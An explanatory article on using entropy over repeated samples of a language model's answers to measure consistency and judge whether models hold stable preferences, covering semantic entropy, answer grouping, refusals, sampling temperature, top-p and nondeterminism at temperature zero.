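# Measuring how much a language model's answers vary: entropy over repeated samples and what it shows about stable preferences

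## What entropy over repeated answers measures, and what a stable preference would be

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can give different answers to the same question. Researchers measure this variation by sending the model one prompt many times, each time in a fresh conversation, and counting how often it gives each answer. Suppose the prompt is "A town can afford a library or a swimming pool. Which should it build?", and 80 replies out of 100 favour the library and 20 the pool. Those fractions estimate the model's *answer distribution*, which is the probability of each possible answer to one exact prompt under fixed settings. *Entropy* summarises how spread out the distribution is in a single number, which is zero when one answer is certain and highest when all the answers are equally likely.

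The measurement needs only the model's replies, not access to its inner workings. Researchers first used it to spot questions that a model was likely to get wrong, and some now also use it to look for preferences and values. If a model picks the library 100 times out of 100, whether it firmly favours libraries depends on what makes its answers vary and on how much we take "favours" to imply.

### Where the variation comes from

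A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it turns those scores into probabilities, samples one token from them, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on all the text before it.

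Sampling one token at a time could produce the 80/20 split. In a made-up example with very short replies, the first token is "Library" with probability 0.48, "Pool" with probability 0.12 and "The" with probability 0.40. After "The", the next token is "library" with probability 0.8 and "pool" with probability 0.2. The total probability of a library answer is 0.48 + 0.40 × 0.8 = 0.80, which leaves 0.20 for the pool. The prompt and the model are the same every time, so the answers vary only because the tokens are drawn at random.

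Longer replies leave more room for answers to vary. If the model reasons before it answers, an early word about children or running costs changes the text that all later tokens build on, and the model may reach a different answer. Answers to factual questions can vary too. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a medical question about the target of the drug Sotorasib. Under identical instructions, a model sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one whose name differs by a single letter.

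The software divides the model's scores by a number called the *temperature* before turning them into probabilities. Lower temperatures concentrate probability on the most likely next token, and at 0 the software always picks that token.

That last setting should in principle make every reply identical, but Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, points out that answers can still differ between calls because of tiny rounding differences in the arithmetic, changes in the provider's infrastructure, or unannounced model updates. An entropy figure is therefore hard to interpret unless it is reported with the model, its settings and the date the answers were collected.

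### The formula and its units

Write p(a) for the probability of answer a. The entropy of the answer distribution is

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

where the sum runs over all the possible answers and an answer with probability zero adds nothing. The quantity −log₂ p(a) grows as an answer gets rarer, so one can think of it as the surprise of seeing that answer, and of H as the average surprise. In the 80/20 case a library reply carries 0.32 bits of surprise and a pool reply 2.32 bits. The average is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, or 0.72 bits.

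| Split between two answers | Entropy in bits | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | 0 | 0 |
| 95/5 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 80/20 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 50/50 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

The entropy of answers to a two-option question is at most one bit. With K options the maximum is log₂ K, or 2.32 bits for five options, so the same entropy means something different on a two-option question than on a five-option one. Entropy also doesn't rise in proportion to the number of minority answers. On a two-option question, 5 minority answers in 100 give more than a quarter of the entropy of an even split. Entropy doesn't depend on which answer is more common, so 80 "library" answers and 20 "pool" answers have the same entropy as the reverse. The counts are still needed to tell which answer the model favours.

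The table has a second column of numbers because researchers report entropy in two units. Logarithms to base 2 give bits and natural logarithms give nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026), which computes entropies over repeated multiple-choice answers, uses base 2. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives an example in which a model names the capital of France as Paris with probability 0.5, Rome with 0.4 and London with 0.1. It reports the entropy as 0.94, which is in nats and equals 1.36 bits. *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) has a plain "log" in its formula and reports that the entropies of wrong answers centre on about 0.5. The unit is probably nats, because the study used five samples per prompt and a four-to-one split among five has an entropy of 0.50 nats, or 0.72 bits.

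Confusing nats with bits can change the interpretation of a result. On a two-option question, an entropy of 0.69 nats means the answers split about evenly. A reader who takes the same figure as bits would conclude that the model chose one option more than four times as often as the other.

### From wrong facts to values

Researchers first used entropy over repeated answers on factual questions. Kuhn and colleagues sampled several answers to each trivia question and computed entropy over their meanings rather than their exact wordings. This variant, called semantic entropy, predicted a model's accuracy better than comparable measures did. Farquhar and colleagues then tested it on 30 combinations of task and model. Its score for telling wrong answers from right ones averaged 0.79, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Arana and colleagues used five samples and did not analyze meaning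 beyond extracting the final answer. Their scores ranged from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Entropy is a useful but imperfect warning sign for errors, because it misses cases where a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Farquhar said this in the University of Oxford (2024) announcement of the work: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, found many such mistakes when they asked two models to predict the emoji that goes with a tweet. The rate at which DeepSeek-V3 repeated its most frequent answer was 53 percentage points higher than the rate at which that answer was correct. For GPT-4o, the gap was 39 points.

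Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) applied the measure to moral questions in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. They gave 28 models a survey of hypothetical dilemmas, called MoralChoice, and computed the entropy of the actions each model chose. They note that this is the same quantity as semantic entropy. Others later applied the measure to opinions and values.

Entropy can be calculated for answers to moral questions in the same way as for answers to factual ones. With trivia questions, researchers could use an answer key to check whether low entropy went along with being right. They found that it mostly did, and identified where it didn't. The library question has no answer key, so treating low entropy as a sign of a preference requires some other test, and that requires some idea of what a preference would look like if the model had one.

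### Four properties that can come apart

A *stable preference* can be defined as a disposition to favour one outcome, where the disposition persists when the question is repeated or reworded, fits the model's other choices and shows in its behaviour. People's preferences can have some of these four properties without the others.

*Repeatability* means giving the same answer each time the identical prompt is repeated. Suppose a diner always orders whatever is at the top of the menu. If soup is at the top every day, he orders soup every day, and his orders have an entropy of zero. If the restaurant moves salad to the top, he orders salad, so his perfectly repeatable choice of soup didn't reflect a preference for it.

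The diner lacks *wording stability*, which means giving the same answer when the wording, the format or the order of the options changes but the question does not. Language models have this problem too. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, describes a study that credited GPT models with human-like preferences in moral dilemmas. Lin reports that Oh and Demberg then reversed many of those preferences by relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), which tests 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term options, treats wording stability as a condition of having a preference. It says that a model whose choice flips with the labels or the order "is not expressing a preference, it is responding to surface form". That may be a little too strict, since a strong habit of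 picking the first option could override a weak preference without removing it. But it is hard to see how anyone could detect such a preference from the flipped answers.

Requiring models to keep the same answer when a question is reworded can eliminate many questions. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) wanted to know what four models believed about 300 subjective questions before having them debate. They asked each model every question five times, took its most frequent answer as its stance, and then asked again in different words. They kept only the 145 questions on which all four models held their stance.

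A stable preference would also have *coherence with other choices*. A friend might consistently prefer tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea, however you ask. Each answer passes the tests of repetition and rewording, but no ranking of the three drinks fits all his answers, so you still don't know which one to serve him. A crude version of this in models is agreeing with everything. Lin cites work by Sühr and colleagues in which models endorsed both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert".

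Coherent preferences can lead to different choices in different contexts. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), which measures how willing models are to gamble, points out that different attitudes to risk may suit different contexts. For example, someone might be careful with a pension and reckless at board games. Unlike the tea drinker's choices, this person's fit together once you know what is at stake in each.

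The last property is *influence on behaviour*. A neighbour might say she prefers cycling to driving however the question is worded, rank the bike above the bus and the bus above the car, and say she would rather lose her parking space than her bike shed, yet drive to work every morning. Her stated preferences are consistent, but they don't affect how she commutes. For a language model, the equivalent question is whether its answers about what it favours have any bearing on the text it writes or the actions it takes when nobody is asking about preferences.

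### Reliability and validity

Psychologists who build tests have long had names for most of these properties. Repeatability corresponds to *test–retest reliability*, the stability of scores when the same respondent takes the same test again. Wording stability corresponds to *parallel-forms reliability*, the agreement between versions of a test that differ in wording but should measure the same thing. Influence on behaviour falls under *validity*, which concerns whether the evidence supports reading the score as a measure of what the tester has in mind. Coherence falls under both reliability and validity, because psychologists count agreement among the items of one test as a kind of reliability (internal consistency) and the expected links to other measures as evidence of validity.

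*Fixed-prompt entropy* is the entropy of the answers to one exact prompt asked repeatedly. Of the items in that list, it bears only on test–retest reliability. A researcher who runs the library prompt ten thousand times will know its answer distribution very precisely, but will have learned nothing about what the model answers when the pool comes first.

Mikaelson and colleagues measured both kinds of reliability on one task, which shows how far apart they can be. They offered models a choice between a sure number of game tokens and an even chance of 20 or nothing, 50 times for each sure amount, and worked out the amount at which a model was indifferent. For Claude Opus 5 that point had a standard deviation of 0.31 game tokens over repeated runs of the same prompt. It moved by 1.46 when they changed whether the model saw all the amounts together or one at a time. GPT-5.6 Sol barely moved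 in either case. (A larger number here means a less stable model, although one sentence in the paper has it the other way round and describes Opus 5 as the more stable.)

Even as a retest, repeated sampling is a weaker test for a model than for a person. People who retake a personality inventory after eight weeks have had time to change their minds, so it is informative that their scores mostly hold up; Lin gives reliabilities of 0.76 to 0.84 for one well-tested inventory over that interval. A model that starts a fresh conversation has no memory of the last one, and nothing about it has changed unless the provider has updated it. Lin argues that retesting such a system instead describes the spread of its replies to a given input. By the same logic, a thousand replies from one model are draws from one distribution rather than answers from a thousand respondents.

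Reliability limits validity, because a measure's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. A test with a reliability of 0.40 can correlate at most about 0.63 with behaviour. High entropy is therefore a reason for caution, although a model that is truly indifferent between library and pool should split its answers, and the split then reflects that indifference. Low entropy raises the limit but doesn't show that the measure is valid. Lin gives the example of a clinical thermometer dropped into boiling water, which shows the same maximum reading every time because its scale stops there, not because the water is at that temperature.

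Testing validity requires a second kind of data. For example, *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) checks reliability by rewording questions and reversing the answer options. It separately tests whether models that score as sexist on a questionnaire also use sexist language in reference letters.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, ran the comparison on a larger scale. He wrote 300 questionnaire items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and put every item to 25 models 30 times. The resulting profiles were highly repeatable, with correlations across runs of at least 0.965. He also collected 2,500 replies to ordinary user requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them for the same traits. The average correlation between the models'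 self-descriptions and people's ratings was 0.09.

With only 25 models, the estimates for single traits are imprecise. For wordiness, the models' self-descriptions had a correlation of 0.40 with the human ratings, though even that could be chance. The result for caution is more informative because the human ratings were most reliable on that trait, so there were differences between models to detect, yet the correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but the raters judged it slightly more guarded than average.

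## Sorting replies into answers that can be counted

Before anyone can compute an entropy, someone has to decide which replies count as the same answer. Suppose that ten fresh conversations about the library and the swimming pool produce these replies, invented for illustration:

1. "The library."
2. "It should build the library."
3. "A library would be the better choice."
4. "I'd go with the library."
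5. "The library, unless the town already has one."
6. "A library, as long as the town doesn't have one yet."
7. "The swimming pool."
8. "It should build the pool."
9. "That depends on what the residents want."
10. "I don't take sides on local spending."

No two of the ten replies match word for word. If every distinct string counts as a separate answer, each has a share of one tenth and the entropy is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten samples. Ten different ways of recommending the library would also give 3.32 bits. So unless replies are very short, entropy over exact strings can't distinguish a model that always picks the library from one that gives a new opinion every time.

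Farquhar and colleagues compared two measures on factual questions: semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, and entropy computed from the probabilities of whole token sequences without grouping. Semantic entropy scored 0.79 at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones, and the ungrouped measure scored 0.69.

### Rules, entailment and judges

The easiest way to group replies is to have the model answer with one word, "library" or "pool", and use a script to look for that word. Anyone can check this rule and get the same result. It fails on a reply like "I'd skip the library and build the pool", which contains both words, so researchers usually ask for the final answer in a fixed format. The format also changes the question, because it doesn't allow replies 5, 6, 9 and 10.

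Kuhn and colleagues grouped free-form replies by *mutual entailment*, treating two replies as having the same meaning if each implies the other. A small text classifier, DeBERTa-large, tests for this. Its input includes the question along with each reply, because "Paris" is only a claim when it answers a question such as "What is the capital of France?" Checked against 300 replies that the team had labelled by hand, the classifier was right 92.7% of the time on trivia questions and 95.5% on questions about a given passage. Those were short factual answers, and I would be surprised if the accuracy were the same for opinions with reasons attached.

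A general-purpose language model can also do the sorting. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han et al., 2024) used DeBERTa to sort short answers and GPT-3.5 to sort sentence-length ones. A general-purpose model can follow an instruction such as "sort these by the building they recommend and ignore the reasons", which is often what a study of preferences needs. But its sorting mistakes change the measured entropy. If all ten replies recommend the library and the sorting model puts one in the wrong group, the measured entropy is 0.47 bits instead of zero.

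### Semantic entropy on ten replies

Kuhn and colleagues' method starts by sampling replies to one prompt. Farquhar and colleagues and Kossen and colleagues both sampled ten, a common number.

The replies then go into groups one at a time. Reply 1 starts the first group. Reply 2 joins it because, given the question, the two replies imply each other, and replies 3 and 4 join for the same reason. Reply 5 recommends building a library unless the town already has one. Reply 1's unconditional recommendation implies reply 5, but reply 5 doesn't imply reply 1, so reply 5 starts a second group, which reply 6 joins. Replies 7 and 8 form a third group, and replies 9 and 10 each get their own.

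The last step is to find each group's probability and apply the entropy formula. In the full version, a group's probability is the sum of the probabilities the model assigned to its strings. In a variant of Kuhn and colleagues' example about the capital of France, "It's Paris" replaces "Rome". Merging it with "Paris" gives the pair a probability of 0.9 and cuts the entropy from 1.36 bits to 0.47.

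The frequency-only version, which Farquhar and colleagues call discrete semantic entropy, uses each group's share of the sampled replies instead. It needs no token probabilities, so it works on models that a researcher can reach only through a provider's interface, and in their tests it performed about as well as the full version. It also avoids a problem with length: a long reply has a lower probability than a short one simply because it multiplies more token probabilities together. (Anyone implementing it from Kossen and colleagues should note that their printed formula divides by the number of groups. It should divide by the number of replies, or the shares won't add up to one.)

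The five groups of library and pool replies have shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 2.12 bits. Many researchers would group replies 5 and 6 with replies 1 to 4, since all six recommend the library. The table shows how this and some other choices change the result.

| Sorting rule | Group sizes | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Exact strings | ten groups of 1 | 3.32 |
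| Mutual entailment | 4, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 2.12 |
| Conditional library replies merged with the other library replies | 6, 2, 1, 1 | 1.57 |
| Replies 9 and 10 also merged, as "no choice" | 6, 2, 2 | 1.37 |
| Replies 9 and 10 deleted | 6, 2 | 0.81 |

Merging groups never raises the entropy. If two groups have probabilities p and q, merging them lowers the entropy by (p + q) times the entropy of the split between them. For the two library groups, the reduction is 0.6 × 0.92, or about 0.55 bits.

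The model and its replies are the same in every row. The right row depends on what the researcher wants to know. Conditions don't matter much in working out which building the model favours, but they do in working out how firmly it favours that building. A study should publish its categories and fix them before anyone looks at the entropies.

Factual questions raise the same difficulty. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some replies gave 1 October 1998 and others just 1998. The method groups replies only if they imply each other, and the year doesn't imply the full date, so it put them in separate groups. It therefore flagged the answer as unreliable, although the model had been consistent by ordinary standards.

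Some researchers only count the groups. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) objects that the count ignores how big the groups are. A nine-to-one split and a five-to-five split both have two groups, but the first has an entropy of 0.47 bits and the second has 1 bit.

Replies can also be compared without sorting them into discrete groups. *SaGE* (Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues, 2024) put moral questions to 11 models in several paraphrases, had a model write down the moral rule behind each answer, and measured how similar the rules were. This method allows for partial agreement between answers, but its score is not an entropy over answers and can't show which answer a model favours. The formula is also puzzling, because five identical rules get equal weights and therefore the highest graph entropy, which the paper interprets as inconsistency.

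### Sampled replies, token probabilities and stated distributions

A researcher can estimate an answer distribution by sampling and sorting replies, or can read the probabilities of "library" and "pool" directly if the provider reveals token probabilities. Researchers have used the direct method to test whether a model's choices between pairs form a consistent ranking. It takes little compute and avoids sampling error.

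Reading probabilities directly agrees with sampling only if it covers all the ways of giving each answer. Suppose the made-up model from the previous section still opens with "Library", "Pool" or "The" with probabilities 0.48, 0.12 and 0.40, but now follows "The" with "pool" four times out of five and "library" otherwise. A researcher who compares only the first tokens "Library" and "Pool" gets an 80/20 split and an entropy of 0.72 bits, which suggests a clear preference for the library. Over full replies, the library's probability is 0.48 + 0.40 × 0.2 = 0.56 and the entropy is 0.99 bits, so the model has almost no preference.

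*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives a medical illustration. Given one prompt, a model answers "urgent review" with probability 0.45 and "immediate escalation" with probability 0.15. Given an equivalent prompt, the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.40. The most likely phrase changes, but both phrases mean that the case is urgent, and their combined probability is 0.60 for each prompt.

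Reasoning widens the gap. The paragraphs a model writes before answering may settle the answer, so the final word can have a probability close to 1 even if another run would end with the other answer. The probability from one run doesn't capture this variation, so a researcher still has to sample many runs.

The remaining option is to ask the model what probability it would give to each answer. A model could reply "70% library, 30% pool" every time and still pick the library in 100 out of 100 conversations. The printed numbers are generated text, and Dixon warns that they may reflect rounding or habits of following instructions. In his experiments, probabilities computed from phrases did better than printed ones.

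*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless uses stated distributions. The researchers asked models how likely a traveller was to fly to each of 300 airports, and judged both reading token probabilities and repeated sampling infeasible at that scale. They were also studying whether the distributions were reproducible, not whether they were correct. For trips from one airport, a single reply from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave 19 destinations a non-zero probability, and 20 replies together covered 32. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the counts were 29 and 100. Stated distributions therefore also have to be sampled repeatedly, and the entropy within one reply is a different quantity from the variation between replies.

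Sampled replies are the safest default for measuring preferences, because they are what the model's users get. Token probabilities are a good substitute when the whole reply is a single letter or word. A distribution that the model itself states is better treated as the answer to a different question.

### Refusals and neutral answers

Replies 9 and 10 choose neither building. Deleting them lowers the entropy from 1.37 bits to 0.81. A forced-choice prompt ("Answer with one word, library or pool") prevents such replies, but the entropy then depends on which building the model picks instead. It is 0.72 bits if both replies become votes for the library and 0.97 if both become votes for the pool.

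Either way, using two categories instead of three lowers the maximum entropy from 1.58 bits to 1 bit. It usually lowers the measured entropy too, but deleting refusals can raise it when most replies are refusals. If a model refuses 90 times out of 100 and splits the other ten replies evenly between the two answers, the entropy is 0.57 bits with the refusals and 1 bit without them.

Both parts are easy to report, because the full entropy equals the entropy of whether the model chooses at all, plus the share of replies that choose times the entropy among those replies. For the ten replies, that is 0.72 + 0.8 × 0.81 = 1.37 bits. A paper that reports only the 0.81 leaves out the 0.72 bits, which is more than half of the variation that isn't due to phrasing.

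Zero entropy can also reflect indifference. If the prompt offers "no preference" as an answer, an indifferent model may select it every time instead of splitting its answers among the other options.

### Kidneys and coin flips

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested how often models take a neutral option. Each of their 14 scenarios describes two patients who need the only available kidney, and gives each patient's age, number of child dependents and level of drinking before diagnosis. The scenarios came from an earlier study of human participants. The team ran all 14 scenarios 60 times on each of nine models from 2024 and 2025, at temperature 1, for a total of 840 replies per model.

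At first the models had to pick a patient. People in the earlier study chose the less popular patient 17.31% of the time. Among the eight models in the paper's comparison, the share of replies that departed from the model's own usual choice ran from 0.24% for Llama 3.3 70B, which is two replies out of 840, to 6.19% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. (The paper gives 2.98% for GPT-4o, but its scenario-by-scenario results add up to only about 0.1%.)

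These averages don't show how unevenly the variation is spread across scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same answer every time in 11 of the 14 scenarios. But when the choice was between a 55-year-old drinker with two dependents and an 18-year-old non-drinker with none, its answers split 58 to 42, an entropy of 0.98 bits.

The comparison with people needs care because the 17.31% reflects disagreement between people, each of whom might give the same answer 60 times in a row. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a single deployed model may handle many cases, so it matters whether its answers match the spread of human judgment. That is a fair reason to make the comparison, but the result doesn't show that a model is more decided than a typical person.

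The second experiment is more informative on that point because it added a third option, "Flip a coin", which let a single respondent express indecision. Every model chose it much less often than people did, though Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than the other models. The team then replaced the coin option with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information". The models rarely chose those either, although the wording made some difference for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

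In these experiments, each model answered the 14 scenarios in one conversation, so the prompt for a later scenario included the model's earlier answers and could differ between runs. When the team asked about each scenario separately, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the coin flip every time in two scenarios where the patients differed only in how much they drank. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B did so in one. Choosing the coin flip every time gives an entropy of zero, as does picking the same patient all 60 times.

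Training can change how often a model takes the neutral option, here a coin flip. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. The models never chose the coin before training but often did afterwards. More than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had picked a patient, and they did not flip in more than 75% of the cases where the person had. A low rate of coin flips may therefore reflect how a model learned to answer more than how strongly it favours one patient.

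### Unanimous wrong answers

Even with good grouping, entropy does not reveal mistakes that a model repeats every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a *self-consistent error* as a wrong answer that a model gives in all 15 random samples and also when the software always picks the most likely token.

Such errors can be common. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in some datasets, when all of a model's replies to a question had the same meaning, the shared answer was wrong nearly half the time. Its results imply an error rate on such questions of about 44% for Qwen3-8B on a set of Chinese factual questions and 25% on English trivia. For a larger model, ERNIE-21B-A3B, the rates were about 23% and 14%. Both models are small by current standards, and stronger ones may well do better on the same questions.

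The entropy formula compares an answer only with other answers the same model might have given. Ma and colleagues tried to add information by using the model's raw scores, before the software turns them into probabilities. On the unanimous questions, their measure scored between 0.59 and 0.67 at separating right answers from wrong ones, where guessing would score 0.5.

Mistakes of this kind can also produce an apparent preference. A model might recommend the library every time because its reasoning always includes the false claim that pools cost ten times as much to run. The entropy would be zero, but a prompt that gave the true costs might reverse the recommendation.

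## Choosing temperature and other sampling settings

Even with fixed categories, the entropy depends on the sampling settings. Temperature matters most, because lowering it can make a slight preference look like a strong one.

### Temperature and a two-way split

Write y(a) for the model's score for token a. At temperature T, the software samples token a with probability

p(a) = exp(y(a)/T) / Σ exp(y(b)/T)

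where the sum runs over every token b in the vocabulary. Suppose the model answers the library question with a single token, and only "library" and "pool" have any real chance. The odds of "library" are its probability divided by the probability of "pool". Both probabilities have the same sum in the denominator, so it cancels, which leaves

odds at T = (odds at 1)^(1/T)

At T = 1 the software uses the model's scores as they are. If that gives a 70/30 split between two answers, the odds are 2.33 to 1. Halving the temperature to 0.5 squares the odds to 5.44, an 84/16 split. Lowering it to 0.2 raises the original odds to the fifth power, or about 69, so the less likely answer comes up only 1.4% of the time.

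| Temperature | Library/pool split | Entropy in bits | Chance that ten samples all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70/30 | 0.88 | 3% |
| 0.7 | 77/23 | 0.78 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 84/16 | 0.62 | 19% |
| 0.2 | 98.6/1.4 | 0.11 | 87% |

A researcher who asks the question ten times at temperature 0.2 will usually get "library" every time and may conclude that the model's preference is firm. At temperature 1, ten repeats would all match only about once in 35 attempts. The model and its scores are the same in every row, so an entropy value can't be interpreted without the sampling settings that produced it.

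Temperatures below 1 exaggerate small leads. A split of 64/36 at temperature 1 becomes about 95/5 at 0.2. At temperature 0, even a 51/49 split should in principle give the same answer every time.

For single-token answers, the formula also works in reverse. A researcher who sees an 84/16 split at temperature 0.5 can take the square root of the odds to recover the 70/30 split at temperature 1. This requires at least a few minority answers, because a unanimous sample fits a wide range of odds. If one two-option question has lower entropy than another at one temperature, it has lower entropy at every other temperature above zero, though the size of the gap changes. With more than two options, the software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one, and changing the temperature can then change which question has lower entropy.

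### Models that reason before they answer

The formula describes how a single token is sampled. A model that reasons first samples hundreds or thousands of tokens before it reaches "library" or "pool", and temperature affects all of them. The answer distribution is then an average over the many lines of reasoning the model might have written. Lowering the temperature changes both how likely each line of reasoning is and how strongly the model favors one answer at the end of it.

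An invented example shows that the formula can fail. Suppose the model writes one word naming a consideration, then its answer. At temperature 1, it writes "reading" with probability 0.40, "exercise" with 0.35 and "heatwaves" with 0.25. After "reading", it picks the library 95% of the time. After either other word, it picks the pool 95% of the time. The pool's total share is 0.40 × 0.05 + 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.59.

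| Temperature | Pool's share according to the two-way formula | Pool's actual share | Actual entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 59% | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 54% | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 86% | 38% | 0.96 |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0 |

As the temperature falls, the pool's lead shrinks and then reverses, because lower temperatures favour "reading", the most likely first word, over the two words that lead to the pool. The two-way formula incorrectly predicts that the lead will grow. Entropy changes little between temperatures 1 and 0.2, rising slightly at 0.5, then drops to zero at temperature 0.

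*Greedy decoding* means always taking the most likely next token, as the software does at temperature 0. In this example it produces "reading" and then "library" every time, although the pool is the more probable answer at temperature 1. "Reading, library" is the most probable single reply, at 0.38, but the pool gets its majority from two different replies, whose probabilities greedy decoding does not add together. A study would therefore correctly report a perfectly consistent choice of the library at temperature 0 and a mild lean towards the pool at temperature 1.

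Nobody can list every line of reasoning a real model might produce and compute this sum, so researchers have to sample complete replies at each temperature of interest.

### Top-p and top-k

Two other settings remove unlikely tokens altogether. *Top-k* keeps the k most probable tokens at each step. *Top-p* adds tokens in order of probability, highest first, until their probabilities total p. The software then samples only from the tokens it kept. In an example from Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With top-p at 0.5, A and B together reach the limit, so the software never picks C.

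Top-p truncation matters more for entropy than for most uses of a model. Suppose a single-token answer splits 95/5 between "library" and "pool", and top-p is 0.95. "Library" reaches the limit alone, so the probability of "pool" becomes zero and the entropy falls from 0.29 bits to zero. Even ten thousand samples would not include "pool". Lowering the temperature leaves a minority answer some chance of appearing, as long as the temperature stays above zero.

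The order in which software applies temperature and top-p can also matter. Google Cloud's description applies top-p first. With the 70/30 split, a temperature of 0.5 and a top-p of 0.8, both answers survive the cut, and the temperature then changes the split to 84/16. Software that applied the temperature first would raise "library" to 84% before the cut, which would then remove "pool". The same settings could therefore give an entropy of 0.62 bits on one system and zero on another.

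When the model reasons first, truncation can remove whole lines of reasoning. In the example with three opening words, a top-p of 0.7 at temperature 1 keeps "reading" and "exercise", whose probabilities add up to 0.75, and drops "heatwaves". It also drops the less likely answer after each word. The model now picks the library 53% of the time, up from 41%. The entropy is still almost 1 bit, so a researcher who looked only at the entropy wouldn't notice that the favourite had changed.

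### Why answers still vary at temperature zero

Many researchers set the temperature to 0 to make a model repeatable. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, tested how well that worked. They ran eight sets of multiple-choice questions ten times each on five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. They did not ask the models to reason step by step. For each set, they counted the questions on which all ten replies matched character for character and those on which all ten gave the same final answer.

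The two counts often differed widely. One set asked which small edit, such as a one-letter change, made a film title or band name funniest. With three worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o did not give ten identical replies to any of the 250 questions, but it chose the same option all ten times on 95% of them. Its choices were much less stable in college mathematics, where it chose the same option every time on half of the questions. Mixtral-8x7B did so on 7%. On some sets, a model's accuracy differed by 5 to 15 percentage points between its best and worst runs. Longer replies varied more, perhaps because each extra token is another chance to diverge.

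Atil and colleagues could only guess why the results varied, because they didn't control the servers. When they ran the small Llama-3-8B model on their own machines without the usual speed optimisations, the results were deterministic, which suggested that the variation came from the way providers run models.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gave a fuller account, which starts with rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A model's scores come from very many additions, so a different order produces slightly different scores.

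Thinking Machines Lab attributes the changing order of additions in ordinary text generation to batching. A server handles several users' requests together, and the software divides up the additions differently depending on how many requests are in the batch. That number depends on how busy the server is, which a user can neither see nor control. The lab rejects the once-popular explanation that the order depends on which of a chip's many parallel processors finishes first. When its researchers repeated one matrix multiplication a thousand times on a graphics chip, they got exactly the same result each time.

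The differences in the scores are tiny, but they matter when two tokens are almost tied for first place, because rounding can then decide which one the software picks. After that, the model continues a different text.

To see how often this happens, the lab asked the open model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". After the lab replaced the relevant software with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. These versions were slower. On a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

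The Feynman replies also show that this kind of variation may have little effect on an answer distribution. If the question had been where he was born, the 992/8 split would have an entropy of 0.07 bits, or zero if Queens and New York City were counted as the same answer.

Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, tried to measure the randomness that remains at temperature 0. They asked GPT-4.1 nano 200 questions 100 times each at temperature 0, stopped every reply at 32 tokens, and recorded the share of identical replies for each question. They then ran two small models on a stable local system at a range of temperatures to find the *background temperature*, at which those models varied about as much as GPT-4.1 nano had. It was 0.05 for one local model and 0.10 for the other, for an average of 0.075.

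The estimates, from only 30 questions per model, were 0.065 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.015 for Grok 3 mini. Claude Sonnet 4 gave 100 identical replies to every question, so its estimate was zero. This was a pilot on models that are now old, and the estimates are rough, as the twofold difference between the reference models shows. Cutting replies at 32 tokens probably also hid some variation, since the Feynman replies didn't diverge until the 103rd token.

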